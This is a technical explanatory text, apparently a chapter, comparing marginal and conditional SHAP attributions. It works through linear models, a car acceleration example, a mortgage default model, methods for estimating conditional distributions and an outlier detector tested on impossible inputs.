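Suppose a model scores how quickly a car accelerates, using its engine power and its weight. Power raises the score and weight lowers it, but the two are strongly correlated because heavy cars usually have powerful engines. Both features are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. With made-up coefficients, the model is

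score = 3 × power − 2 × weight

A car one standard deviation above average in both power and weight gets a score of 1. The average score is 0, so the attributions have to add up to 1.

### Marginal SHAP for a linear model

A linear model has the form f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M. Let μᵢ be the average of feature i. To compute v(S), marginal SHAP averages the output over the absent features, so each absent feature j contributes βⱼμⱼ. When feature i becomes known, βᵢxᵢ replaces βᵢμᵢ and the other terms stay the same. The change is therefore the same in every order, and the Shapley value is

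φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Aas and colleagues derive this formula for independent features, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that marginal SHAP gives the same result when the features are correlated. The formula doesn't include the correlation. For the car, power gets +3 and weight gets −2.

The background data affect the attributions only through each feature's average, so drawing each absent feature separately would give the same result. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that on a linear model, marginal SHAP gives the same attributions as two methods based on the model's gradient, if all three use the same baseline. This agreement can show that the code works, but it isn't independent evidence for the explanation.

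### Why impossible inputs do no harm here

The same argument works for any additive model, in which each feature has its own function, possibly a curved one, and the model adds up the results. If f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_M(x_M), then

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

Bordt and von Luxburg prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) that marginal SHAP recovers each feature's function in an additive model, no matter how strongly the features depend on each other. They trained an additive model on real data and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

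Marginal SHAP still runs an additive model on spliced rows, but these cause no trouble. The body mass index from the first section is a useful comparison. The index itself isn't additive, because it divides weight by the square of height. Its logarithm is additive:

log(index) = log(weight) − 2 × log(height)

For the same person and the same four background rows, marginal SHAP attributes +0.24 to height and −0.32 to weight on the log scale. The calculation still includes the spliced row with a height of 152 cm and a weight of 92 kg, but the model only adds a term for each value, and each value belongs to a real person. An impossible combination can distort the attributions only if the model contains an interaction, as the outlier detector in a later example does.

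Whether a model has interactions can depend on the scale of its output. Logistic regression, for example, is additive in the log odds but not in the probability. The formula βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is therefore exact for the log odds, but explanations of the probability depend on the spliced rows.

### Conditional SHAP for two features

Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation. Suppose the two features are standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ. If the first has the value x₁, the expected value of the second is ρx₁. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, cars whose power is one standard deviation above the mean have an expected weight 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.

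Leaving out the constant β₀, which cancels, the value functions are:

| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | β₁x₁ | β₁x₁ + ρβ₂x₁ |
| Second | β₂x₂ | β₂x₂ + ρβ₁x₂ |
| Both | β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ | β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ |

In the conditional version, the first feature contributes β₁x₁ + ρβ₂x₁ if it comes first and β₁x₁ − ρβ₁x₂ if it comes second. The average of the two is its Shapley value, and the second feature's follows in the same way:

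φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

Each conditional SHAP formula is the marginal attribution plus a correction. The corrections are equal and opposite, so they move credit from one feature to the other without changing the total.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same formulas for any two standardised features with correlation ρ. This is slightly too general, because the expected value of one feature must also be a linear function of the other. Normal distributions and pairs of binary features meet this condition, so the formulas apply to the meeting room example. In standardised form, its model has β₁ = 1/2, β₂ = 0 and ρ = 1. When the lamp and the switch are both on, the formulas give 1/4 each, as before.

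### +3 and −2, or +0.75 and +0.25

Suppose the correlation between power and weight is 0.9. For the car with x = (1, 1), the correction for power is 0.45 × (−2 − 3) = −2.25. Conditional SHAP therefore attributes +0.75 to power and +0.25 to weight, whereas marginal SHAP attributes +3 and −2.

The marginal result looks wrong to someone who knows that power and weight rise together. Cars as heavy as this one have an average score of 0.7, above the overall average, so a high weight is normally a sign of a quick car. The attributions also seem too large, because power alone gets +3 while the model's scores have a standard deviation of only about 1.5. The +3 is the score of a car with this much power and an average weight, but only about 2% of cars with this much power are that light or lighter.

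The marginal result, however, describes the model exactly. If we change the weight field from 1 to 0 and leave power alone, the score rises from 1 to 3. If we instead change power from 1 to 0 and leave weight alone, the score falls to −2. The conditional attribution of +0.25 to weight would mislead someone who wanted to know how to get a higher score, because adding weight lowers the score of every car.

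The conditional numbers measure what a person learns from the two values. If the person learns the power first, the expected score rises to 1.2, because a car this powerful is probably heavy as well. Learning that the weight is 1 instead of the expected 0.9 then lowers the expected score by 0.2. If the person learns the weight first, the expected score rises to 0.7, and power adds the remaining 0.3. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives 0.75 for power and 0.25 for weight.

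Rozenfeld objects that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. He shows that its results are the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first feature influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. His arithmetic is correct and is a good reason not to read +0.25 as the effect of weight. But the order in which someone learns two facts needn't be a causal order, so the objection is weaker if the attributions are meant to describe the information each feature provides about the prediction.

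The conditional result also depends on how strong the correlation is:

| Correlation | Power | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a correlation of 0.8, conditional SHAP gives weight an attribution of exactly zero, although the model relies on it heavily. The unread switch was the opposite case, since it got credit without affecting the output. A zero from conditional SHAP therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. The estimate of the correlation also matters, because weight's attribution has opposite signs at 0.7 and 0.9.

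### When the two versions agree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that marginal and conditional SHAP coincide only when the features are mutually independent. They can still coincide for a single prediction when the features are dependent, as they did for the product of two identical features in the first section. For a linear model with two features, the correction disappears whenever β₂x₁ = β₁x₂, that is, when the case's values are in the same proportion as the coefficients.

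For the model f = x₁ + x₂ and the case (1, 1), both versions give each feature an attribution of 1, whatever the correlation. Learning either value changes the expectation for the other by the same amount, so the effects on the attributions cancel.

For the case (1, −1), the same model outputs 0. Marginal SHAP gives +1 and −1, but with a correlation of 0.9, conditional SHAP gives +1.9 and −1.9 because the high first value raises the expected second value, which is actually low. So conditional SHAP doesn't always shrink attributions or make them more alike. Bordt and von Luxburg use this model to show that conditional SHAP doesn't recover additive models when features are correlated, because the attribution of x₁ changes with x₂ even though the model only adds them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) states that in linear models generally, one feature's attribution doesn't depend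 on another feature's value. With correlated features, this is true only of marginal SHAP.

Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They simulated three normally distributed features, each with a true coefficient of 1, at correlations from 0 to 0.98. Kernel SHAP, which assumes independence, was less accurate than all their conditional methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured accuracy by distance from exact conditional SHAP values, so the test shows how much the two versions differ, not which one is right.

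The distance grows with the correlation only up to a point. In a two-feature version of the test, the correction is (ρ/2)(x₁ − x₂). Its standard deviation peaks at about 0.27 when the correlation is 2/3 and falls to about 0.10 at 0.98, because strongly correlated features rarely have very different values. The disagreement over the car is much larger because the coefficients in that example have opposite signs.

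### A check with three features

Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a model with three standardised features and coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, and explained its prediction for the input (1, 1, 1). They considered independent features, a correlation between the second and third only, and an equal correlation between all pairs. When the features are independent, conditional SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3, the same as marginal SHAP. They report that under conditional SHAP, correlated features share the credit from their coefficients.

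The two-feature formula covers the second arrangement, because the first feature is independent of the others and keeps its attribution of 1. The third arrangement requires averaging over all six orders. If one feature has the value 1, the expected value of each of the others is ρ, and if two do, the expected value of the last is 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The exact conditional attributions are:

| Correlation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
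|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 between features 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 between features 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 between all pairs | 1.58 | 2 | 2.42 |
| 0.9 between all pairs | 1.92 | 2 | 2.08 |

This matches the reported result. But the attributions move together here because all the coefficients are positive and all the values are equal. In a case like (1, −1), they would move apart.

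Chen, Janizek and colleagues also found that sampled estimates of conditional SHAP converge more slowly as the correlation increases. When the features are independent, each one's contribution in a linear model is the same whatever order the features are added in, so a single order is enough. Correlation makes the contributions depend on the order, so the estimate has to average over many orders.

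For more features, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues give a general formula in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (2026). Each conditional attribution is a weighted sum of the deviations of all the features from their means, and the weights depend only on the coefficients and the covariances. The time needed to calculate the weights grows exponentially with the number of features, but Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out that they have to be calculated only once. After that, explaining another case takes a few matrix multiplications. The SHAP package's explainer for linear models offers both versions, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses it to compare them.

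### Where opposite signs come from

The negative coefficient for weight makes physical sense in the car model, but in other models training can produce large coefficients of opposite sign by chance.

When two features are nearly identical, raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount has little effect on a model's predictions. Changing the coefficients from (0.5, 0.5) to (3, −2) changes a prediction by 2.5 × (x₁ − x₂), which is close to zero for almost every case in the data. The training data therefore determine the sum of the coefficients well but their difference poorly, and ordinary linear regression sets the difference to whatever value best fits the noise.

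For n training cases and noise with standard deviation σ, the standard errors are approximately

- σ√(2 / (n(1 + ρ))) for the sum of the coefficients
- σ√(2 / (n(1 − ρ))) for their difference.

With 20 cases, σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the standard errors of the coefficients' sum and difference are 0.22 and 3.2. The coefficients (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same sum, and their differences, 5 and 0, are only 1.6 standard errors apart, so chance could easily explain the gap. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the features are exact copies, no amount of data can determine the difference. *Feature Importance* (2023) notes that a confidence interval for an importance measure based on the coefficient would then be infinitely long.

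This instability carries over to marginal SHAP attributions. For the case (1, 1), one fitted model gets attributions of +3 and −2 and the other gets +0.5 and +0.5, although the two make nearly the same predictions. At a correlation of 0.99, conditional SHAP gives the first model 0.525 and 0.475, close to the second model's 0.5 and 0.5.

The ranking of the features can still change if the order of their coefficients does. The gap between the two conditional attributions is (1 − ρ)(β₁ − β₂) in this case, so the feature with the larger coefficient ranks first, even if only by a small margin. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) makes a related argument about feature importance over a whole data set. If equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. The paper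 adds that conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem when the features have equal causal effects. Its remedy is to average the attributions of many trained models and accept ties. Averaging gives a more stable description of the data, but it doesn't explain the particular model that made a decision.

Coefficients with opposite signs can also be the best possible solution. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model with two inputs, one containing a signal plus noise and the other only the noise. For example, one microphone could pick up a voice and a hum, and the other just the hum. The coefficients (1, −1) remove the hum and recover the voice perfectly. The second input, called a suppressor, is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction, like the breakfast in the glucose test.

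Marginal SHAP gives the second microphone credit whenever the hum differs from its average, and conditional SHAP generally gives it credit too. The model does use the second microphone, but Wilming and colleagues consider this credit misleading because they call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

A user can't tell from SHAP values alone whether +3 and −2 come from a suppressor or from an accident of training. Refitting the model on fresh samples can help, because accidental coefficients change a lot from one sample to the next, while a suppressor's coefficient stays negative.

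## A mortgage default model explained two ways

For a linear model, averages and correlations are enough to calculate both versions of SHAP exactly. But most models people want explained aren't linear, and nobody knows the exact distribution of their features. Aas and colleagues dealt with both problems in a model that predicts mortgage default from a year of bank transactions.

The data contain six daily series for each customer: the balances of the checking, savings and credit accounts, their sum, the number of transactions on the checking account and the amount paid into it. The 28 features are computed from these series and include means, minimums, maximums and standard deviations. Aas and colleagues trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees on 12,696 cases and tested it on another 1,921. Its AUC was 0.88, which means a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly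 chosen non-defaulter 88% of the time.

Features like these can't be independent. For example, the highest number of transactions in a day is never below the daily mean. Marginal SHAP ignores such constraints, so it may run the model on a row that combines values from different records and has a maximum below the mean.

### Opposite explanations for one customer

Aas and colleagues explained the model's predictions with Kernel SHAP, which computes marginal SHAP, and with their own estimate of conditional SHAP. The two methods agreed closely on two features that are almost independent of the rest: the standard deviation of savings divided by mean savings, and the same ratio for incoming payments. The methods differed widely on the standard deviation of the number of transactions and on the highest checking balance, both of which depend strongly on other features.

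Aas and colleagues then sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation and added up the attributions in each group. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under conditional SHAP and lowered it most under marginal SHAP. A bank using these numbers to explain its decision would present the same facts as the customer's greatest weakness or greatest strength, depending on the method.

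Such a reversal can occur even when both calculations are correct. In the car model, weight got −2 from marginal SHAP and +0.25 from conditional SHAP, and both were exact. In the mortgage model, however, part of the difference may be estimation error, because the conditional attributions are only as good as the estimate of the conditional distribution. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that the true values are unknown here, but they trust the conditional explanation more because of their results on simulated data.

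### Estimating the conditional distribution

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* keeps the regression step of Kernel SHAP and changes only how the method fills in absent features. It proposes four ways of doing this.

The simplest assumes that all the features are jointly normal, so it needs only their means μ and covariances Σ, estimated from the training data. If S is the set of known features and A the set of absent ones, the absent features are also normal, with

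mean = μ_A + Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_AA − Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SA

If two standardised features have correlation ρ and the known one equals x, the absent one has conditional mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². For a linear model, the mean is enough to calculate the expected output. An XGBoost model's output changes in steps, so the method has to draw many values of the absent features and average the outputs.

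Bank balances are far from normally distributed, because a few customers have very large ones. The second method, a Gaussian copula, therefore assumes normality only for how the features depend on each other. It converts each value to the standard normal value at the same percentile, so a balance higher than 97.5% of the others becomes 1.96. It then draws values for the absent features on this scale and converts them back to their original units.

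The third method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It fills in the absent features from background rows, as Kernel SHAP does, but gives more weight to rows that resemble the case. The weight of a row is exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the case on the known features alone. With one known feature, D is the difference between the row's value and the case's value, measured in standard deviations. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

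The body mass index example, with its person of 152 cm, shows what the bandwidth does.

| Bandwidth σ | Weight of A (155 cm) | B (165 cm) | C (178 cm) | D (190 cm) | v({height}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 12% | 2% | 25.7 |
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30.5 |

With a very large bandwidth, every row counts equally and the method becomes marginal SHAP. A small bandwidth uses only similar rows, but there may be so few that the average is unreliable. Aas and colleagues either chose the bandwidth, σ, with a statistical criterion, which takes a lot of computing time, or set it to 0.1.

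Fewer rows are similar when more features are known, so the fourth method uses nearby rows only for small sets of known features (up to three in the simulations). For larger sets, it uses one of the other two methods. For the mortgage model, Aas and colleagues combined nearby rows with the normal distribution, using a bandwidth of 0.1.

### Grouping correlated features

To form the 12 groups, Aas and colleagues measured the dependence between each pair of features with Kendall's τ. Across all pairs of customers, τ is the share in which the customer with the higher value on one feature also has the higher value on the other, minus the share in which that customer has the lower value. The distance between two features is 1 − |τ|, so strongly related features are close together whether the relation is positive or negative.

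A clustering algorithm then merges the closest features step by step. It measures the distance between two groups by their least related members, which prevents a chain of moderately related features from ending up in one group. One group contains the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the number of transactions, and another contains a single feature. The number of groups depends partly on a tuning parameter, which Aas and colleagues set themselves.

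Grouping helps because conditional SHAP often divides credit among many related features. If ten of them each get a small amount, they may all be missing from a list of the most important features, although together they would be near the top. Grouping can also remove the disagreement between the two versions of SHAP. They divide the credit between the car's power and weight very differently, but the total is +1 either way.

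The totals always agree if the groups are independent of each other and the model is a sum of functions, one for each group. They didn't agree in the mortgage model, so there must still be some dependence between groups, interactions across groups or estimation errors.

There are two ways to compute a group's attribution, and they can give different results. Aas and colleagues added up the attributions of single features. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group as a single player in the Shapley formula, so that its features become known all at once. They prove that the two results are equal under the same two conditions, that the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions.

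Suppose the meeting-room data contain the lamp reading, an exact copy of it, and the switch. Conditional SHAP divides the 1/2 equally among the three, giving each 1/6, so the lamp's total is 1/3, twice the switch's. If the lamp readings are grouped as one player, the lamp and the switch get 1/4 each, no matter how many copies of the lamp reading the data contain.

Treating groups as players also saves a great deal of computation, because 12 groups require calculating v for 4,096 sets, compared with about 268 million for 28 features. It also helps marginal SHAP, because each spliced row then takes all the values in a group from the same customer. For example, if the mean and the maximum number of transactions are in one group, no spliced row can have a maximum below the mean.

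Jullum and colleagues also suggest grouping features by meaning. For a house price model, the groups might be the house itself, luxury amenities, location, surroundings and past sales. They say there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be useful.

They acknowledge that grouping features can hide the contribution of a single one. The car's total of +1 doesn't show that weight lowers the score. If the lamp and the switch form one group, the group gets 1/2, which doesn't show which of the two the model uses. For the bank customer, learning that "checking account activity" raised the predicted risk would be less useful than learning which aspect of it did.

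### Two benchmarks with opposite verdicts

Aas and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data, where they could calculate the exact conditional attributions. With three features, they used a linear model and an XGBoost model trained on the sum of three step functions. They tested each with a normal distribution, a skewed one with heavy tails, and a mixture with two peaks. For each combination, they drew ten training sets of 2,000 rows and explained 100 new cases per training set.

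Kernel SHAP was less accurate than the paper's conditional methods in every case except when normally distributed features had almost no correlation. Among the conditional methods, the one that assumes a normal distribution was best for normally distributed features, and the one that uses nearby rows was best for the mixture.

Another test used ten features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions chosen to resemble the mortgage data. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and exact conditional attributions.

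| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Nearby rows | 0.307 |
| Nearby rows and Gaussian copula | 0.236 |
| Nearby rows and normal distribution | 0.199 |

Tree SHAP, a variant for tree models, did about as badly as Kernel SHAP. The copula did worse than the plain normal distribution, although it is meant to handle skewed features. Aas and colleagues used the most accurate method in this test for the mortgage model, assuming it would also be the most accurate there.

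Janzing and colleagues ran a similar comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They also simulated normally distributed features, three in one test and ten in another, and used linear models with random coefficients, some of which they set to zero. In each of 1,000 runs, they compared the attributions with βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean. Marginal SHAP came much closer to these values than conditional SHAP did.

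They repeated the test with real measurements from smartphone sensors (561 features and 10,299 rows). In each run they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. Marginal SHAP, computed with the SHAP package, again did better than conditional SHAP, computed with the nearby-rows method of Aas and colleagues in the shapr package.

Each side measured error as the distance from its own preferred answer. Janzing and colleagues used a target that marginal SHAP computes exactly for a linear model, so its only error came from estimating the means from a sample, and it had no error for features with a coefficient of zero. Aas and colleagues took exact conditional SHAP as the truth, so Kernel SHAP would still have had error with unlimited data.

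The car example shows that we can learn little from such a comparison. Even if we know both pairs of attributions exactly, the errors depend on which pair we treat as the truth. Marginal SHAP has a mean absolute error of 2.25 and conditional SHAP has none if we choose the conditional pair, and the errors swap if we choose the marginal pair.

Aas and colleagues show in their tests that ignoring dependence approximates conditional SHAP poorly, and that their own methods approximate it much better. This matters to anyone who accepts the 2017 definition. Janzing and colleagues show in theirs that conditional SHAP doesn't recover the coefficients of a linear model, even when the conditional distribution is known.

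In both sets of tests, the function behind the explained model adds up the features' effects. Impossible inputs do no harm in an additive model, so the tests largely don't address the most serious objection to marginal SHAP. An XGBoost model of mortgage default, however, may well contain interactions between features.

A fairer design measures each method against its own target. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) does this for feature importance over a whole data set, defined as how much of the variance in the model's output the features account for. The model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, and x₂, a feature it doesn't use, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁.

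The true marginal importance of x₂ is 0, and its true conditional importance is 1.28. The 1.28 comes from the term 2x₁, which has a variance of 4. The variable x₂ alone can predict 64% (0.8²) of that variance, or 2.56. It adds 2.56 if it becomes known before x₁ and nothing if it becomes known after, so the average is 1.28. In 60 simulated data sets of 500 rows, x₂ was significant every time under the conditional method and 5% of the time under the marginal method, the rate expected by chance. Both methods estimated their own target well, and Gnasso concludes that they measure different things.

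For tree models like this mortgage model, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting marginal SHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when the correlation is structural, for example when two columns are functionally related. The mean and the maximum of the same series are nearly functionally related, so by that rule the bank should look at both explanations.

In practice, the choice of software often determines whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that the SHAP package mainly estimates marginal values and shapr conditional ones. According to *shapr*, almost all other packages compute only marginal values.

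### When no two customers are alike

Conditional SHAP has a practical problem that marginal SHAP doesn't. As Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out for the diabetes data, averaging only over exact matches gives every feature the same credit if each of the case's values is unique. For a customer whose balances match nobody else's to the cent, each of the 28 mortgage features would get 1/28 of the difference between the prediction and the base value. The explanation would be the same for any model with the same prediction and base value.

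Weighting nearby rows avoids equal attributions only if the bandwidth is large enough. If the background data include the customer whose prediction is being explained, a bandwidth close to zero puts all the weight on that customer's own row, and the attributions become equal again. With larger bandwidths, the attributions depend on which bandwidth was chosen, and most readers of the explanation will never see that setting.

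*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares a much wider range of methods. Some, like those above, draw values for the absent features. One of these fits a decision tree for each set S and draws the absent values from training rows in the same leaf as the case. Another trains a single neural network to fill in whichever features are missing. Both can handle categorical features such as occupation, which the original methods of Aas and colleagues can't handle directly.

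Other methods estimate v(S) by training a regression model to predict the original model's output from the known features alone. If the regression model is trained to minimize squared error, its best possible prediction is the conditional average, which is v(S) by definition. One can train a separate model for every set of known features, or a single model on data in which each row appears once for every set, with the absent values masked. With the second option, 1,000 rows become 254,000 if there are 8 features and 65.5 million if there are 16.

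Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming a particular distribution only if it is nearly correct, because the approach is then usually the most accurate. Otherwise, they suggest a method that learns the distribution from the data, or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained. Regression is often slow to train but explains new cases quickly, while methods that draw absent values tend to train quickly but explain new cases slowly.

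### Foundation models and confidence intervals

Large neural networks used to be impractical here because a separate model had to be trained for every set of features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and predicts the outcome for new rows without further training. To estimate v(S), they give it only the columns in S, together with the outputs of the model they want to explain.

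For real data, where the exact attributions are unknown, they score each method by the average squared difference between its estimate of v(S) and the model's full prediction. Even a perfect estimate scores above zero, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. But this unavoidable part is the same for all methods, so a lower score means a better estimate of the conditional average. The score can't be used to choose between marginal and conditional SHAP, because its target is the conditional version.

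On abalone data with seven features and an average correlation of 0.89, TabPFN scored 1.135 and marginal SHAP scored 8.679. In a version with an eighth feature, TabPFN improved on the best earlier method by about 3% and took 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor.

TabPFN's results were weaker for tree-based models, whose output changes in steps. Olsen and Christensen say that it does slightly worse than tree-based regression on these models, but the gap was large for a random forest that predicts wine quality. Separate random forests scored 0.071, the best version of TabPFN 0.129 and marginal SHAP 0.145. The mortgage model also consists of trees, so tree-based regression would probably suit it better than TabPFN.

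The shortcut of giving TabPFN the full table once and marking each case's absent features as missing also failed. TabPFN can handle missing values, but on the abalone data with seven features this gave scores of 5 or more, probably because the synthetic training data contained few cases with entire columns missing.

All of these methods are still slow when there are many sets. For a data set with 14 features and 16,384 sets, estimating each set separately with TabPFN took between 11 hours and three days, depending on the settings. The 28 mortgage features have 16,384 times as many sets, so any method has to sample the sets or group the features. *shapr* describes an improved sampling method that pairs each set with its complement and corrects the weights. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5% to 50% of the sets.

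Most conditional estimates also come without a measure of uncertainty. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for the importance of features over a whole data set, but they become unreliable when features are strongly correlated. With two features at a correlation of 0.9, the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 73% of simulations for one feature and 68% for the other, and larger samples didn't solve the problem. The intervals also missed the true value more often when the method assumed the wrong form of dependence. In a test with features that are most strongly related at low values, intervals based on a Gaussian copula contained the true value in only 80% and 88% of simulations.

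When features are correlated at about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty or reporting one importance for the whole group.

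## An outlier detector tested on impossible inputs

Marginal SHAP avoids these estimation problems because it ignores which values occur together. The drawback is that it runs the model on combinations that never occur. In the meeting room, the lamp is on exactly when the switch is on. Suppose we add a term to the model that matters only when the lamp is on and the switch is off:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c × x₁(1 − x₂)

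For every real room the new term is zero, so the output is still x₁, whatever c is. For the impossible room the output is 1 + c. When both are on, the value functions are:

| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lamp | 1 + c/2 | 1 |
| Switch | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If only the lamp is known, marginal SHAP takes the switch from a random room. The output is 1 if that switch is on and 1 + c if it is off, so the average is 1 + c/2. The lamp adds 1/2 + c/2 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. The switch adds nothing if it comes first and −c/2 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal attributions of 1/2 + c/4 for the lamp and −c/4 for the switch.

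| c | Output for the impossible room | Lamp | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

These four models give identical outputs for all real rooms. With c = −2, the attributions match those of a model that uses only the switch. Conditional SHAP gives 1/4 and 1/4 in every row.

The data can't determine c. The term x₁(1 − x₂) is zero in every training row, so every value of c fits equally well, and testing the model on more rooms wouldn't reveal a difference. A training method that penalises large coefficients would set c to 0, while another method might leave it at an arbitrary value. (Someone who wants a particular explanation could also choose c on purpose, as the example of the income model will show.)

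Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe the general case in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. If d hidden variables determine n features almost exactly, the features satisfy n − d equations. The meeting room has one, x₁ − x₂ = 0. Since the left-hand side is zero for every real case, adding it to any of the model's inputs doesn't change the outputs for real cases. Conditional SHAP explains all the resulting models identically, but marginal SHAP may explain each one differently. This ambiguity remains even for additive models, which have no interactions for spliced rows to trigger. A model that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂ agree for every real room, yet marginal SHAP credits only the lamp for the first and only the switch for the second.

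### Five features out of line

Frye and colleagues measured how often marginal SHAP gives a wrong explanation in a simulation where they knew the right one. They generated 10,000 data points, each with 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of that value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value.

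They then trained an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and flags points that only a few splits separate from the rest. They repeated this with several noise standard deviations σ from 0.01 to 0.15, and the forest detected outliers with 100% accuracy every time.

A point is an outlier here because its first five features don't match the others. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest Shapley values. By this criterion, marginal SHAP was wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at σ = 0.15. Conditional SHAP's error rate was far lower at every noise level. For one outlier, marginal SHAP assigned feature 7, which was normal, a larger value than features 2, 4 and 5.

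This happens because splicing itself creates outliers. For example, an outlier might have its first five features near 1 and its other 15 near 0. If only features 6 to 13 are known, those eight values are not unusual. But marginal SHAP fills in the other 12 features from random rows, and in about half of those rows the values are near 1. In those cases, the spliced row has eight features near 0 and 12 near 1, a more extreme mixture than any real outlier. When Frye and colleagues plotted the forest's outputs for sets that leave out the first five features, the conditional calculation matched the outputs for real data, but the marginal one produced many false outliers.

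If we ignore the noise and the rare outliers in the background data, we can calculate the effect exactly for an idealised detector that outputs 0 when all 20 features agree and 1 otherwise. In the marginal version, the first feature to become known always raises v from 0 to 1/2, because half the background rows disagree with it. The first feature that disagrees with the known ones then raises v to 1. In the conditional version, v stays at 0 until a feature disagrees with the known ones, and that feature raises it to 1.

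| Method | Each of the five mismatched features | Each of the 15 others |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.150 | 0.017 |

Conditional SHAP gives the mismatched features nine times as much credit as the others, while marginal SHAP gives them only three times as much. Marginal SHAP still ranks the mismatched features first, so false outliers alone don't explain the errors in the experiment. But the smaller gap makes the ranking easier to reverse when the features are noisy and the forest responds to some of them more than others.

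Drawing each absent feature separately would be even worse. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this amplifies the off-manifold problem, and the idealised detector is an extreme case. Twenty separately drawn features would all agree only about twice in a million draws, so the base value would be almost 1. The detector's output for an outlier is also 1, so there would be almost no difference between the two for SHAP to explain.

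The criterion is strict, since a single misplaced feature makes an explanation wrong. A random ranking would pass only once in 15,504 tries, so marginal SHAP did far better than chance even at the highest noise level. The criterion is also based on why the point is unusual, which may differ from how the forest uses its inputs. The forest's random splits may actually make it more sensitive to feature 7 than to feature 2.

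Conditional SHAP also had an advantage, because Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distributions they had used to generate the data. In real data, few rows resemble an outlier, so the conditional distribution is hardest to estimate for the cases an outlier detector is meant to find. Still, the results have been a strong argument for the conditional version. *InstaSHAP* (2025), for example, cites the off-manifold problem and uses conditional values throughout.

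### A useful feature with a negative value

Frye and colleagues also averaged attributions over a data set. For each case, they explained the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The averages, called global Shapley values, add up to the model's accuracy (here, the average probability it gives to the correct class) minus the accuracy it would have if its predictions were shuffled among the cases. Each global value is therefore naturally read as the feature's share of the accuracy.

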